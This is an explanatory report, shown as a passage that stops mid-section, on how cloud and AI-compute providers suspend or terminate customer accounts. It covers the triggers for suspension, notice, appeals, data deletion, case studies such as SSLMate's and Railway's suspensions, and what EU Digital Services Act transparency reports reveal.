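# Notice, Explanation and Appeal for Customers Cut Off by Cloud and Compute Providers

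## What does it mean to be cut off by a cloud provider?

A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing, storage and networking over the internet. The best known are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Firms that rent out the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, often called compute providers, are in the same business. A cutoff is any decision by the provider that stops a customer from using a service, whether for an hour or permanently. Providers cut off spammers, thieves and people who do not pay, but sometimes also customers who have done nothing wrong.

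Mell and Grance's *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, a widely used document from the US standards agency, describes a shared pool of servers, storage, networks and applications that customers can take up and release "with minimal management effort or service provider interaction". A firm that needs a hundred servers can order them through a web page or a program and have them in minutes. The provider keeps the machines and allocates them through software, so it can also withdraw them through software, without sending anyone to unplug them.

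Losing one cloud account can stop a whole business at once. An online shop, for example, may keep its website, customer database, login system and backups with a single provider. Google Cloud's *About resource hierarchy* describes a tree with the customer's organization at the top, optional folders for departments below it, and then projects, which hold the storage and the virtual machines (computers simulated in software on the provider's hardware). When Google suspends a project, it shuts down everything running there. A suspension can also disrupt machines that the customer keeps elsewhere. Khanduri and De Arkland's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how this happened to the hosting company Railway after Google mistakenly suspended it in May 2026.

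### Suspension, termination and narrower restrictions

A suspension is a cutoff that the provider can reverse, and the provider keeps the account and usually the data. Termination permanently ends the contract or account, and the provider usually deletes the data afterward.

Under its standard customer agreement, AWS (2026) may suspend "any portion or all" of its services to a customer, immediately upon notice, if it reasonably determines that the customer's use is a security risk, could harm other customers, could expose someone to liability or could be fraudulent. It may also suspend a customer for a material breach of the agreement or an unpaid bill. The customer still owes any fees AWS charges for the suspended period and gets no credit for the downtime. AWS may terminate the agreement without a reason if it gives 30 days' notice, and it then leaves the data in place for another 30 days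 so that a customer who has paid up can retrieve it. This retrieval period does not apply when AWS terminates for cause or to satisfy a government, so the customers with the most reason to dispute a termination have the weakest contractual claim to their data.

A suspension can also turn into a termination because time passes. AWS closes a suspended account if the customer doesn't get it reinstated within 30 days. Sixty days after closure, the customer permanently loses the account and AWS deletes its contents. Google marks a suspended project for deletion after nine months and completes the deletion about 30 days later, though it deletes some stored data much sooner. According to Microsoft's *Azure subscription states*, Microsoft permanently deletes a disabled subscription (the container that holds a customer's Azure resources and their billing) after 1 to 90 days, depending on its type.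 Until then, the virtual machines are off but the storage stays readable, so the customer can copy files out and set up somewhere else.

Some restrictions are much narrower. Programs log in to AWS with access keys, which work like passwords, and developers sometimes publish one by accident along with their code. When AWS detects an exposed key, an automated system blocks certain actions an intruder would want to take, such as creating new resources, but leaves existing workloads running. AWS then tells the customer which key leaked, where it appeared, if known, and when AWS found it. A provider can therefore respond quickly and automatically without cutting the customer off entirely, at least when it knows exactly which credential is the danger. This works less well when the provider suspects that the customer is the attacker.

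### The levels of an account

How much a customer loses depends on which level of the account is cut off. At Google, the widest level is the identity account, the login for Gmail, Drive and Photos as well as Google Cloud. Google may disable it for breach of any Google terms of service, so a violation in Google Photos can in principle lock an owner out of a company's servers. Google sends the notice to a secondary email address or phone number, if it has one, because the main mailbox is closed too. Google advises giving every project more than one owner, so that the project stays up if one owner's account is disabled and another owner is still active. A second owner does not help if Google suspends the project itself for a violation.

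More narrowly, Google can bar a person from Google Cloud alone, typically for repeated violations, and leave the Gmail account working. Suspending a billing account, the payment arrangement behind one or more projects, stops every resource attached to it. A project suspension stops one project. AWS can act more narrowly still, since its *Abuse notice FAQs* list individual resources as possible targets, along with particular services and the entire account.

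A firm that keeps its experiments and its online shop in separate projects can keep the shop running when the provider suspends the experiments. But if both projects use the same billing account, a payment problem will take both offline.

### What triggers a cutoff

Providers list most forbidden conduct in an acceptable use policy. Google Cloud's policy prohibits illegal activity, malware, phishing (fake pages that trick people into giving up passwords), spam and computer break-ins. It also covers AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Contracts add financial and legal grounds for cutting a customer off. Providers rarely document each decision from start to finish, so the middle column below is partly inferred from how they describe their systems.

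| Trigger | Is the decision normally automated? | How urgent is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid bill | Yes, by billing rules | Low; the provider risks only money |
| Suspected payment fraud | Yes | High; the provider usually acts first and reviews later |
| Hijacked account or leaked key | Yes | High; an intruder can do damage within minutes |
| Cryptocurrency mining | Detection mostly is | High if the account is stolen, otherwise moderate |
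| Malware, phishing, attacks on others | Partly; scans and outside complaints both start cases | Often 24 hours to respond, none in an emergency |
| Prohibited content | Partly; staff often assess a complaint | Varies from a copyright dispute to child abuse material |
| Sanctions and export controls | Software screens, staff usually confirm | High; the law may forbid any further service |
| Government order | No; lawyers or other staff handle it | The order sets the deadline |
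| Dangerous use of AI | Detection is; a review may follow | Depends on the harm in prospect |

Suspensions over payment are the most automatic and the easiest to reverse. A customer who settles an AWS debt by credit card gets service back automatically within minutes, while on Azure this can take up to 24 hours. Microsoft also disables free trials when the credit runs out, which spares the user an unexpected bill. Google has recently moved toward acting before a customer owes anything. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded a September 2026 revision that lets Google suspend a customer who pays by a slow method, such as bank transfer, if Google reasonably judges that the customer might not pay.

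Fraud detection relies on signals that honest customers also produce. Arinzechukwu Ezeanya (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a customer that Azure automatically places a hold when it detects apparently suspicious activity or a new payment method. According to Google Cloud's *Policy violations FAQ*, algorithms compare a project's history and resource use with the behaviour of legitimate customers and of malicious projects. A growing company that suddenly orders many more machines can resemble a thief doing the same. When a provider wrongly flags a legitimate account as abusive, the result is called a false positive. Google says it is extremely rare for innocent, intentional behaviour to be flagged, but gives no figure.

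Cryptocurrency mining is one example of why providers act quickly. It earns digital coins by running computers continuously, so a thief who breaks into a customer's account can keep the coins and leave the customer with the bill. AWS's *Securing compromised EC2 instances implicated in abuse reports* lists unauthorized mining alongside password-guessing and attacks that flood other systems with traffic. Under its October 2025 terms, Google Cloud (2025) may immediately suspend a customer who mines without written approval, and may also do so for a suspected intrusion, a breach of export controls or a threat to its infrastructure. For other violations of the acceptable use policy, Google first asks the customer to correct the problem, and may suspend the customer if they don't do so within 24 hours.

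AWS sets a similar deadline for complaints from outsiders. It forwards the complaint in an abuse notice and may block resources or suspend the account if the customer does not reply within 24 hours. Its Trust & Safety team reviews each report and works out who is responsible, partly from the internet address in use at the time. A company with engineers on call can easily reply within a day, but a small firm whose only administrator is away for the weekend may miss the deadline.

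Unlike the other triggers, sanctions and government orders may leave the customer with nothing to fix. AWS may terminate immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to cover requests made without a court order.

Google runs automated safety tools on its generative AI services. If the tools detect possible abuse, Google may log the customer's prompts to decide whether a violation occurred. Google can do this for models it serves itself, but a customer that rents chips and runs its own model on them sends Google no prompts to inspect. The provider then has to judge from cruder evidence, such as the amount of computing used or a report from outside.

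### Notice, statement of reasons and appeal

Three protections can make a cutoff less harmful. Notice means telling the customer that a cutoff will happen or has happened. A statement of reasons explains the decision by naming the rule the provider applied and the facts it relied on. An appeal is a request to review the decision, ideally by someone who did not make it.

Suppose a four-person firm runs a booking system for veterinary clinics, and its cloud provider emails to say that it has suspended the firm's account. The firm has received notice but no explanation. The email does not include the rule or the facts behind the suspension, so the staff cannot tell whether to look for an unpaid invoice, an intruder or a complaint about a web page. They also cannot appeal, because their reply bounces and the provider offers no other way to request a review.

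Real messages mix the three in other ways. In February 2026 a customer posting as 최성현 (2026) quoted a message from Microsoft in *Reactivate Subscription*. Microsoft had disabled an Azure subscription over "suspicious activity or a Terms of Use violation" and invited the customer to request a review by its security team. This customer had notice and a form of appeal. The stated ground, however, covers nearly every trigger in the table except an unpaid bill, which makes an appeal hard to write, and the customer did not know what to do next.

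The AWS contract lets the company cut off a customer "immediately upon notice", so the customer may learn of the shutdown only as it happens, with no time to fix a fault or move data. A provider may also give its reasons late, or only on request. When Google suspends a customer immediately under its 2025 terms, it promises to give the basis for the suspension if the customer asks and the law allows it.

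### Due process and private firms

Due process is the legal term for fair procedure before or soon after a serious loss, and it mainly binds governments. The US Constitution forbids the federal government and the states to take a person's life, liberty or property without it, and courts have generally read this to require notice and some chance to be heard. A public agency has to meet that standard when it stops someone's welfare payments, but a company that stops serving a customer ordinarily does not, because the constitutional rule restrains only the state. The company's obligations come from its contract and from particular statutes, including the EU's Digital Services Act. The contracts offer customers little protection. AWS, for example, disclaims liability for lost profits and for the unavailability of its services, and caps most other claims at what the customer paid for the service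 concerned over the previous 12 months.

Some people argue that private firms should be held to a standard of due process. They point to the size of the customer's loss and to the provider's power to write the rule, decide that the customer broke it and carry out the penalty, often before hearing from the customer. Opponents reply that a company may choose whom it deals with, that customers can go to a competitor, and that delay helps attackers. The argument about competitors is weak once a cutoff has happened, because the customer can no longer reach its data and software. The argument about delay is strong when a hijacked account is attacking other people, but weak when the customer is only late paying an invoice.

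### Downstream users

A downstream user is a person or firm that depends on the suspended customer and has no contract with the provider. In the example, the veterinary clinics and the pet owners trying to book are downstream users. One suspension can affect many of them. In *Suspended Google Cloud Project*, the developer fernandoredondo (2026) reported that about 1,200 paying users, including students preparing for exams, could not log in after Google suspended his project over a suspected hijacking. Railway had more than three million users running around 10 million services, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026), and many of those services presumably had users of their own.

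A customer's end users can cause a cutoff as well as suffer from one. AWS holds its customers responsible for what their end users do and may suspend a customer over an end user's conduct. It owes those end users no support unless a separate agreement provides for it. When the customer's service goes offline, end users usually have to rely on the suspended customer for news, and that customer may have lost the systems it would use to contact them.

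## What notice, reasons and appeals do suspended customers get?

Google Cloud, AWS and Microsoft each publish some procedure for customers they suspend, and Google's is the most detailed. All three procedures depend on the customer reading an email and then reaching the provider. In the best-documented complaints, the customer either did not read the email or could not reach the provider.

### The published procedures

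When an algorithm flags a project, Google Cloud normally emails the owner a warning that explains what is wrong and how to fix it. It skips the warning when a violation creates a security emergency. Google asks owners not to reply to the email but to submit an appeal through the console, the website where customers manage their cloud services. The appeal should describe how they use the project and what they have changed. Google promises that a team member will answer within two business days. Owners of projects that are already suspended can appeal in the same way.

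A customer who thinks the algorithm made a mistake uses the same form, and Google asks for a business justification for the behaviour. In its advice on abuse notifications, Google Cloud says an appeal should include the cause of the problem, the steps taken to resolve it, whether the behaviour was intentional, whether someone had broken into the project, and the billing account ID. The advice gives no deadline for Google's reply. Most of these items apply only if something did go wrong, so a customer flagged by mistake has no cause or fix to describe.

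By default, Google Cloud sends the warning to the email address used to create the project, which may belong to someone who has left the company. Customers can add other recipients under the "Suspension" contact category. After a suspension, Google emails the owner again with appeal instructions. It waits nine months before marking a project for deletion, much longer than AWS or Microsoft allows. This wait does not fully protect a customer whose billing account stays suspended, because Google may permanently remove some resources from the attached projects.

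Google's procedure works least well for customers who have lost their whole Google account, including Gmail. Google tells them to ask support to re-enable the account, and to contact support by logging in to that same account. The notice Google sends to a backup address or phone includes a separate appeal link only "where applicable".

AWS handles abuse complaints by email, writing to the account's primary contact and to a security contact if the customer has named one. It forwards the complaint, sometimes with extracts from the complainant's logs, so the customer has something specific to answer. A customer who disagrees can reply with reasons and ask for more time. AWS promises to email the customer once it has reviewed the reply, but doesn't say when.

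A customer often needs to get into a blocked server to remove whatever caused the block, so AWS lets customers ask for access back on the condition that they fix the problem immediately. For customers on its Enterprise and Unified Operations support plans, AWS also sends the notice to the staff who look after their account.

AWS's *My account is suspended, and I want to regain access* provides a separate verification form for customers who cannot sign in. According to this 2024 guidance, which is mainly about unpaid bills, AWS can delete resources while an account is suspended, even before it closes. A customer can reopen a closed account within 90 days, after which AWS deletes what is left in it, but must pay any outstanding balance within the first 60 days.

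AWS is more lenient with customers of its bulk email service. According to its *Amazon SES Sending review process FAQs*, AWS sometimes stops a customer's email at once. In other cases it puts the account under review, notifies the customer and lets them keep sending while they fix the problem. If they haven't fixed it by the end of the review period, AWS may pause their sending. Giving customers time is reasonable where the harm builds up slowly, as with a poorly kept mailing list.

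Microsoft makes its main promises in its online subscription agreement, which dates from March 2019. It gives notice before a suspension unless it reasonably believes it must act immediately. For an unpaid bill, it gives at least 30 days' notice. It also promises to suspend only as much of the service as necessary, and only for as long as the problem lasts. Microsoft's *For Online Services* contains similar limits for breaches of the acceptable use policy. These terms are better than AWS's, but the promises in the agreement don't cover free trials and other limited offers.

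Under the same agreement, Microsoft may terminate a subscription and delete the data without any retention period if the customer hasn't fully dealt with the reasons for a suspension within 60 days. It may also terminate a subscription it has suspended more than twice in 12 months. The clause makes no exception for suspensions that Microsoft imposed by mistake, so a customer could in principle lose the subscription after repeated false positives.

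| Provider | Where the notice goes | Warning before suspension | How to appeal | Promised reply time | When data may be deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Project owner, plus any suspension contact | Yes, except in a security emergency | Form in the console, after login | Two business days | Nine months, then about 30 days |
| AWS | Primary and security contacts | Usually for outside complaints; the contract also permits suspension at the moment of notice | Reply to the abuse notice or support case | None | 30 days to closure, then 90 days; some resources sooner |
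| Microsoft Azure | The customer's contact for notices | Yes, unless Microsoft sees an urgent need | Support request | None | 60 days if the problem remains; some subscriptions sooner |

Microsoft's public help contains little about appeals. Its guide to disabled subscriptions deals mostly with billing problems, such as expired credit, spending limits and late invoices, and does not explain how to dispute a finding of abuse. Some customers ask on Microsoft's public support forum instead. In *Azure Subscription Terminated for Brute Force Activity*, Victor (2026) describes receiving a notice and a case number after Microsoft detected apparent password-guessing from his subscription. He wanted to dispute the finding, but the portal would not accept a support ticket from a disabled subscription. Another user suggested replying to the original email.

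Pittman (2026), in *Buisness Account Disabeled by Microsoft for Policy issues?*, described the same obstacle. Pittman had been testing security software and believed that Microsoft had suspended the account under its acceptable use policy. The portal blocked support tickets, and in 15 phone calls Pittman reached a person only once, before the line dropped. An AI tool on the forum answered within a minute, and its suggestions included opening a new trial account to file a ticket about the locked one. A Microsoft moderator replied ten days later and explained that the suspension came from a fraud check, which was not the reason Pittman had been trying to address. The moderator advised filing a request for manual review from any part of the portal that still worked.

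CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, incorporates a separate acceptable use policy into its *Terms of Service*. The policy applies as soon as a customer creates an account. A CoreWeave contract reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Processed Customer Data Clause in Contracts* lets a customer request deletion of its data when the account closes. CoreWeave then deletes the data after a recovery period, but the public copy does not show how many days that period lasts.

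Under its *Custom Instance Agreement*, GPUhub, a smaller chip-rental firm, monitors the content that customers make available through its customised service. If it finds anything illegal or "non-compliant", it suspends the account immediately and ends the service, and it may report suspicious activity to the police. A customer training an AI model at the time would lose any work since the last saved copy, and possibly access to that copy.

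### SSLMate's three suspensions

SSLMate helps companies obtain and monitor the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. It uses Google Cloud mainly to connect to customers who also use Google Cloud. With their permission, SSLMate's software logs in to their Google accounts and updates their domain name records. In *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time*, SSLMate's founder, Andrew Ayer (2025), describes how Google broke those connections once in 2024 and twice in the autumn of 2025.

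Google sent no email about the first suspension. The connections began to fail, but Ayer didn't notice right away because the error messages appeared only on the customers' screens. When he tried to log in, Google told him that his account was disabled.

Google's support staff replied faster than the customer expected, but they required him to write from the email address attached to the account. Google had disabled that address, so his message bounced. When he wrote from another address, the staff at first refused to discuss the case because it was the wrong one. They also asked for his project IDs, which he could only look up by logging in.

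Google has a good reason to check identity, because a thief could pose as a locked-out owner. But Google had disabled the address it wanted the customer to write from and closed the console that listed the project IDs. Owners could pass these checks only if they had already saved the information elsewhere.

Ayer eventually verified a phone number and got back into the console, where two projects were still suspended, including the one his customers relied on. The next day he received an automated email saying Google had restricted his access to Google Cloud, and he lost the console again. Twelve hours later, Google emailed to say it had reinstated his projects, but he still couldn't open the console. He regained full access seven hours after that.

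Google seems to have lifted its restrictions on different levels of the account at different times, so it could correctly email an owner that a project had been reinstated while the owner still could not access it.

After this, Ayer set up an automatic check to alert him if many connections failed at once. It went off on Friday 24 October 2025. This time he could log in, and he soon received emails saying that Google had reinstated his projects based on information he had provided. He had received no notice of the suspension, and he describes no appeal.

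The alert went off again a week later. He found Google's notice and an appeal form only by checking the console. The notice cited a terms-of-service violation in the project that ran the customer connections, but did not identify the rule he had broken or what he had done. He appealed that day. On Sunday he learned from an automated email that Google had suspended all of SSLMate's access to Google Cloud.

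On Monday, his post about the suspensions reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Google reinstated most of the projects shortly afterward and the rest within hours. It did not explain any of the three suspensions or tell him how to avoid another.

Google arguably met its two-day target in the last suspension, since it restored the account on a Monday, one business day after a Friday appeal. The timing suggests that publicity helped, although Google may have been about to restore the account anyway. Google did much worse on notice, since it promises an email when it suspends a project but Ayer received none at the start of any of the three suspensions.

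The missing explanation also caused practical problems. SSLMate's project logs in to many other companies' accounts, which might look like an intruder's activity, but this is only a guess. Ayer had built the system from a suggestion in Google's documentation. The pattern of failures was also puzzling, because one customer's connection kept working through every suspension, although it used the same project as the others.

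Ayer did not know what to fix, so he decided he could no longer rely on the design. One alternative was for customers to give SSLMate a permanent key, which is simple but dangerous if it leaks. The other was a safer login method that requires each customer to complete seven setup steps. He expected to choose the safer method and lose the simple setup that had been one of SSLMate's selling points.

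### Railway's nine-minute suspension and eight-hour outage

Railway, which runs other companies' software partly on Google Cloud, was in a much stronger position than SSLMate to get help. It spends about $2 million a month with Google, according to The Stack, and has an account manager there. Khanduri and De Arkland, who work at Railway, published a detailed timeline of the mistaken suspension on 19 May 2026.

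| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring raises an alarm |
| 22:19 | Engineers discover that Google has suspended the account |
| 22:22 | Railway files an urgent ticket and contacts its account manager |
| 22:29 | Google restores account access, but the machines are off and the disks unavailable |
| 22:35 | Railway's services outside Google start to become unreachable |
| 23:09 | The first disk returns |
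| 23:54 | All disks are ready, but the network is still down |
| About 01:30 | Networking returns and machines begin to start |
| 04:00 | Railway's main services work, while some customers' software is still restarting |
| 06:14 | Railway treats the outage as over and continues monitoring |

Google reversed the suspension nine minutes after Railway says it began, but the outage lasted nearly eight hours. Restoring the account gave Railway permission to use its systems again but did not restart any of them, so the disks, network and machines each had to recover separately. Railway had all its disks back before midnight, then waited more than an hour and a half for the network. When Railway published its timeline, it was still waiting for Google to confirm whether that delay was on Google's side.

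The outage also got wider after Google had corrected the mistake. Railway's machines at AWS and in its own facilities kept running, but the information needed to route visitors to each customer's software came from a system at Google. Railway's other locations held temporary copies of this information, which began to expire at 22:35, six minutes after the account came back. Visitors could then no longer reach the machines at those locations.

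Restarting everything at once caused more problems. Railway had to pause its customers' software updates to keep a backlog from overwhelming its systems. GitHub, the code-hosting site many customers use to log in, started limiting Railway's requests because there were so many, which blocked some logins again. Railway also lost its records of who had accepted its terms of service, so users had to accept them again.

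InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* reported that Railway's customers could not reach their database backups while Railway's dashboard and API were down. One customer described an emergency move to Azure.

For Railway's customers, the outage lasted until their own software worked again. A provider that measured only how fast it reverses mistakes would miss that delay and record this case as a success. This is one reason a warning can help more than a fast appeal. With even an hour's notice, Railway might have kept its traffic information available elsewhere, and the machines outside Google could then have stayed online. Khanduri and De Arkland accept that Railway was responsible for depending so heavily on one provider, and the company is now reducing Google to a backup role.

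The nine-minute figure is uncertain. Railway dates the suspension to 22:20, but its alarms began ten minutes earlier and its engineers had found the cause by 22:19. Google may have started the suspension sooner than Railway thought, or shut services down in stages. Sharwood (2026), in *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage*, quoted Railway engineer Angelo Saraceno, who put the first signs of trouble at around 22:00 and complained that Google's support team took an hour to engage.

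That complaint is hard to fit with an account that came back at 22:29. Railway's public status page is also confusing, because it records an escalation to Google at 22:43, after account access had returned. Perhaps the account manager got the suspension lifted and the support team joined later to help with the disks and network. This doesn't change the length of the outage much, but it leaves unclear who at Google responded and how quickly.

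### Whether Google warned Railway

Khanduri and De Arkland write that Google made "no proactive outreach to individual customers" beforehand, because the automated action affected many accounts at once. TechRadar, without naming its source, reported instead that Google had already warned affected users about suspicious activity and possible lockouts, and that it had detected a surge of abuse, mainly cryptocurrency mining, across a large number of accounts.

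Both accounts could be true. TechRadar did not report that Railway itself received a warning, and Google may have warned the accounts where it saw mining and then suspended a wider group. A warning may also have gone to an address nobody at Railway was reading. Saraceno suggested that Railway had somehow triggered an enforcement rule, but this was a theory he offered while the company was still gathering facts.

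If Google did warn Railway, the warning never reached anyone who could act on it. If it didn't, Google either departed from its normal procedure or relied on the exception for security emergencies. A sudden wave of mining might justify that exception for accounts that were actually mining, but it is a weaker excuse for an account that Google suspended by mistake.

Google could clear this up by publishing when it sent the warnings and to whom. It had not answered The Stack's request for comment when the article was published, and InfoQ found that Google had issued no public explanation of the suspension. Google does not appear to have published one since. Khanduri and De Arkland noted that they might revise their report after Google finished an internal review, so even Railway had only an incomplete explanation.

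### Earlier promises of reform

Google promised to do better in 2018. In June of that year, an administrator at an unnamed company complained that Google had abruptly shut down a system that monitored hundreds of wind turbines and dozens of solar plants in eight countries, citing potential suspicious activity. The administrator found no phone number to call, and the customer chat was off.

Brian Bender, a regional head of engineering support at Google, apologised on 2 July and promised additional measures for evaluating suspect accounts, more notice, and more opportunities for customers to fix problems, according to eWEEK's *Google Criticized for Shutting Down Cloud Account Without Warning* (2018).

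Google now has a written appeals procedure and a contact category for suspensions, which may be partly a result of that promise. But Google doesn't seem to have reliably kept its promise of more notice. SSLMate received no suspension email in 2024 or 2025, and Railway denies that Google contacted it before acting in 2026. Sharma's *A Google account ban just went viral* (2026) reports that Google admitted another mistaken lockout in November 2026 and promised easier recovery by text message.

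DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud provider, made promises of its own in 2019 after it cut off Raisup, a two-person firm. An automated system had mistaken a burst of computing for abuse. Staff unlocked the account, but the system locked it again, and staff then refused to reactivate it. DigitalOcean reversed that decision and apologised after a complaint by Raisup's founder spread on Twitter.

In its account of the incident, DigitalOcean acknowledged failures in both the automated checks and the human review, and promised to improve them. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it did, because customers can notice and report a missing warning email but can see an extra internal review step only if the company publishes evidence of it.

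UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, often comes up in the same discussions because Google deleted its cloud systems in 2024. According to The Stack, Google said its own staff had left a setting blank, which gave the service a fixed term and caused its automatic deletion when the term ended. Because the deletion was an administrative error, the case is poor evidence of how Google treats customers it suspects of abuse.

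### Customers without an audience

The well-known cases come from customers who could attract attention. Railway had millions of users and a large bill, Ayer's post was popular with programmers, and Raisup's founder found an audience on Twitter. Customers who got a quick, polite correction had little reason to write about it, so public complaints probably make the procedures look worse than they are on average. But some small firms that lost their accounts and gave up may never have complained publicly, and some complainants may have broken the rules. Public complaints therefore can't be used to estimate how often suspensions are wrong.

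Customers' posts can show that the promised procedure sometimes fails, and those by little-known customers are useful because they describe what happens when a case gets no publicity. *No response to an appeal for a suspension of project* (Khaled_m, 2025) describes a wait of more than eight days for Google to answer an appeal over alleged intrusion attempts. The console sent the customer back to the appeal form and allowed no corrective action. The reply marked as the best answer on the forum contrasted the official two business days with "the reality" for appeals over major violations.

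Other customers waited longer. The customer who posted *Google Cloud project suspension appeal* had appealed three times and heard nothing after 19 days. When they tried to open a support case, Google's site redirected them to the page about the restriction. In *Gemini Access Blocked for "Policy Violation"*, a customer who had lost access to Google's AI models had waited more than two weeks. Their basic support plan covered only billing questions, and they could not upgrade it through the console.

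An AWS customer described similar uncertainty in *AWS account suspended after security case escalation* (2026). The customer admitted missing an earlier notice that a third party might have accessed the account. AWS suspended it on 18 June 2026, and applications used by patients and doctors went offline. The customer was ready to make every change AWS wanted but could not find out how long the security team's review would take. AWS staff replied on the forum that the company automatically opens a support case in such situations, with the reason for the suspension and the steps to end it, but they did not say how long the review would take.

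In *Requesting Help*, a business owner reported that, after ten days of suspension, Google had sent only an automatic acknowledgment of the appeal. The owner had kept both the live data and the backups with Google, and the only copy they could still access was a month old. The owner then filled in a different form, which opened a new case, and Google replied within a few hours that it would review the suspension.

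## What do transparency reports say about cutoffs?

In a transparency report, a company periodically publishes counts of government requests, enforcement actions or appeals. These reports are the natural place to look for numbers on cutoffs, since individual complaints can't provide reliable ones. Cloud providers publish many transparency reports, but most count government demands or complaints about illegal content, so a customer cut off over a bill or a suspicious burst of computing may not appear in any of them.

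### Government demands

Google launched its first transparency report in 2010, according to Google's *PDF Download Center*. Early transparency reports mostly counted demands from police, courts and other authorities for user data or for the removal of content users had posted. Many more technology companies began publishing them after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about American surveillance in 2013 and customers wanted to know what companies were handing over.

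Google still publishes worldwide counts of both kinds of demand. In a footnote to its *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), Google describes these counts as voluntary and warns that they may not be comparable with the figures EU law requires.

Microsoft publishes a country-by-country report on the removal requests it receives. In the second half of 2025, it received 2,249 requests from South Korea and acted on 2,230. It acted on 133 of 201 from France and none of the 14 from Russia. But the report covers consumer services such as Bing, OneDrive and MSN, so it would not include a government request to take a company's servers off Azure.

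Counts like these help a customer judge the risk of a government order, which is only one reason a provider might cut off a customer. As far as anyone knows, Google suspended SSLMate and Railway under its own rules, so neither case would appear in a report on government demands.

### What EU law adds

Cloud providers now publish some information about their own enforcement in the EU. Article 15 of the *Digital Services Act* (DSA), the EU law on online intermediaries, requires hosting services to report on their content moderation at least once a year. Content moderation means enforcing the law or the company's own rules against what users post or store, and the DSA's definition expressly includes suspending or terminating an account.

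A host must report how many orders it receives from EU governments and how many notices it receives from outsiders about illegal content. It must also report how many restrictions it imposes on its own initiative, sorted by type of violation, detection method and kind of restriction. For complaints about its decisions, it must report how many it received, how long it took to decide them and how many decisions it reversed. If it uses automated tools, it must describe them and give some indication of their accuracy. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are generally exempt.

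AWS's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), a page on its community help site, links to one transparency report for 17 February to 31 December 2024 and another for all of 2025. AWS also released the 2024 figures as a machine-readable file. The page had about 1,200 views.

Microsoft reports on each service separately. Its *Report Summaries* lists 30 DSA reports for 2025, including one for Azure and others for Outlook, Teams and several parts of Xbox. An earlier list includes an Azure report for February to December 2024. A separate Azure report is useful because a company-wide total would mix business customers who lost their servers with players banned from Xbox.

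In early 2025, Google's list of reports had none devoted to Google Cloud. It included a DSA report for Google's online platforms, hosting services and intermediary services. Google Cloud would belong in that group, but the list didn't name the services the report covered.

Google's most detailed DSA report covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, which face stricter EU rules because of their size. Google can evidently count its decisions in detail, and correct the counts, when the law requires it. In the first half of 2025, it received 935,387 notices about Maps, almost all of them alleging defamation, and processed 616,632 without human involvement. It also corrected the number of child-abuse notices on Maps in an earlier report from 0 to 107.

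### What three smaller hosts count

Akamai delivers websites through a worldwide network of servers and rents out cloud computing. In February, Akamai (2026) published a DSA report that covers only the first half of 2025. Dataweb Global is a much smaller company that rents out servers. Free is a French internet provider that also hosts data.

| | Akamai | Dataweb Global | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
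| Period | January–June 2025 | 17 February–31 December 2024 | 2024 |
| Government orders | 49, all for information | 2 | 76 for information; removal orders covering 8,714 items |
| Notices or abuse cases | 13,973 | 31,701 | 1,334 |
| Time to act | 5 days on average | Median of 6 to 12 hours, by category | Normally within 48 hours |

The hosts receive very different complaints. About three quarters of Akamai's cases concern security, including 3,381 about servers left open to misuse, 1,475 about phishing and 993 about attacks on logins. Dataweb Global's *DSA Transparency Report 2024* records that about 96% of notices to the company allege intellectual property infringement. A customer with a badly configured server needs a different kind of warning from one with pirated films, so readers can learn little from the total number of notices about how a host treats either customer.

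None of these figures is a count of suspensions. Akamai uses software to sort complaints and forward them to the customer, who can contest them. If the customer doesn't respond in time, Akamai can automatically restrict their network access. It handles child abuse material, trademark complaints and some copyright complaints manually.

The automatic restriction works much like AWS's 24-hour deadline, but Akamai does not report how many customers it restricted this way or how many of them later turned out to have done nothing wrong. Akamai says it does no content moderation on its own initiative, because it acts only after receiving a valid notice.

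Akamai also reports 402 cases under the heading "Internal Handling System". These seem to be further reports of abuse rather than appeals by customers, because the section describes them as notices about Akamai's caching service, which keeps temporary copies of websites. However, the report's introduction calls them complaints, which suggests appeals. Akamai gives no number for reversals.

Dataweb Global took 36,744 actions in response to its 31,701 notices. One notice can list several web pages, so it is normal for actions to outnumber notices. The table does not separate file removals from server shutdowns, which affect customers very differently.

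Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires hosts to distinguish between actions based on the law and actions based on their terms. Dataweb Global reported identical totals for both categories, and so did Free in its *Digital Services Act (DSA) Transparency report 2024* (2025). Everything they removed may have broken both the law and their terms, but even then the figures don't show which one each host relied on.

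Free reports that it acted on all 1,334 notices it received. It may have counted every notice it processed as an action. If it instead removed something each time, either every complaint was justified or its review was not very strict. Free couldn't count the removal orders it received from French authorities because an automated system handles them, but it reports that they covered 4,760 items involving copyright and 3,715 involving phishing.

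Free also says it does no content moderation as a host, since its customers are responsible for what they publish. On that basis, it leaves out the parts of Article 15 on own-initiative moderation and automated tools. This is reasonable if Free never looks for violations itself. But the claim that it does no moderation at all is hard to accept, because making illegal content inaccessible after a complaint counts as content moderation under the DSA.

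Advanced Hosting's *DSA Transparency Report 2025* (2026), which also covers Dataweb Global, describes the process in more detail. Reviewers first check a complaint against company policy, then pass difficult cases to compliance managers, legal specialists and finally a lawyer. The company says it doesn't monitor customers' content and relies on outside reports to detect misuse, but a few paragraphs later it says it uses algorithms to detect content that may break its policies, and that people review what the algorithms flag. A customer would want to know which is true, since the algorithms could flag an innocent account that nobody had complained about. The main text is descriptive, and the figures are in a separate file.

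### Cutoffs that may not count as content moderation

The DSA defines content moderation as activity by providers aimed at "illegal content or information incompatible with their terms and conditions" that customers have provided. A phishing page clearly fits this definition. On an ordinary reading, other common triggers for a cutoff fit it badly or not at all, although regulators or courts could read it more broadly.

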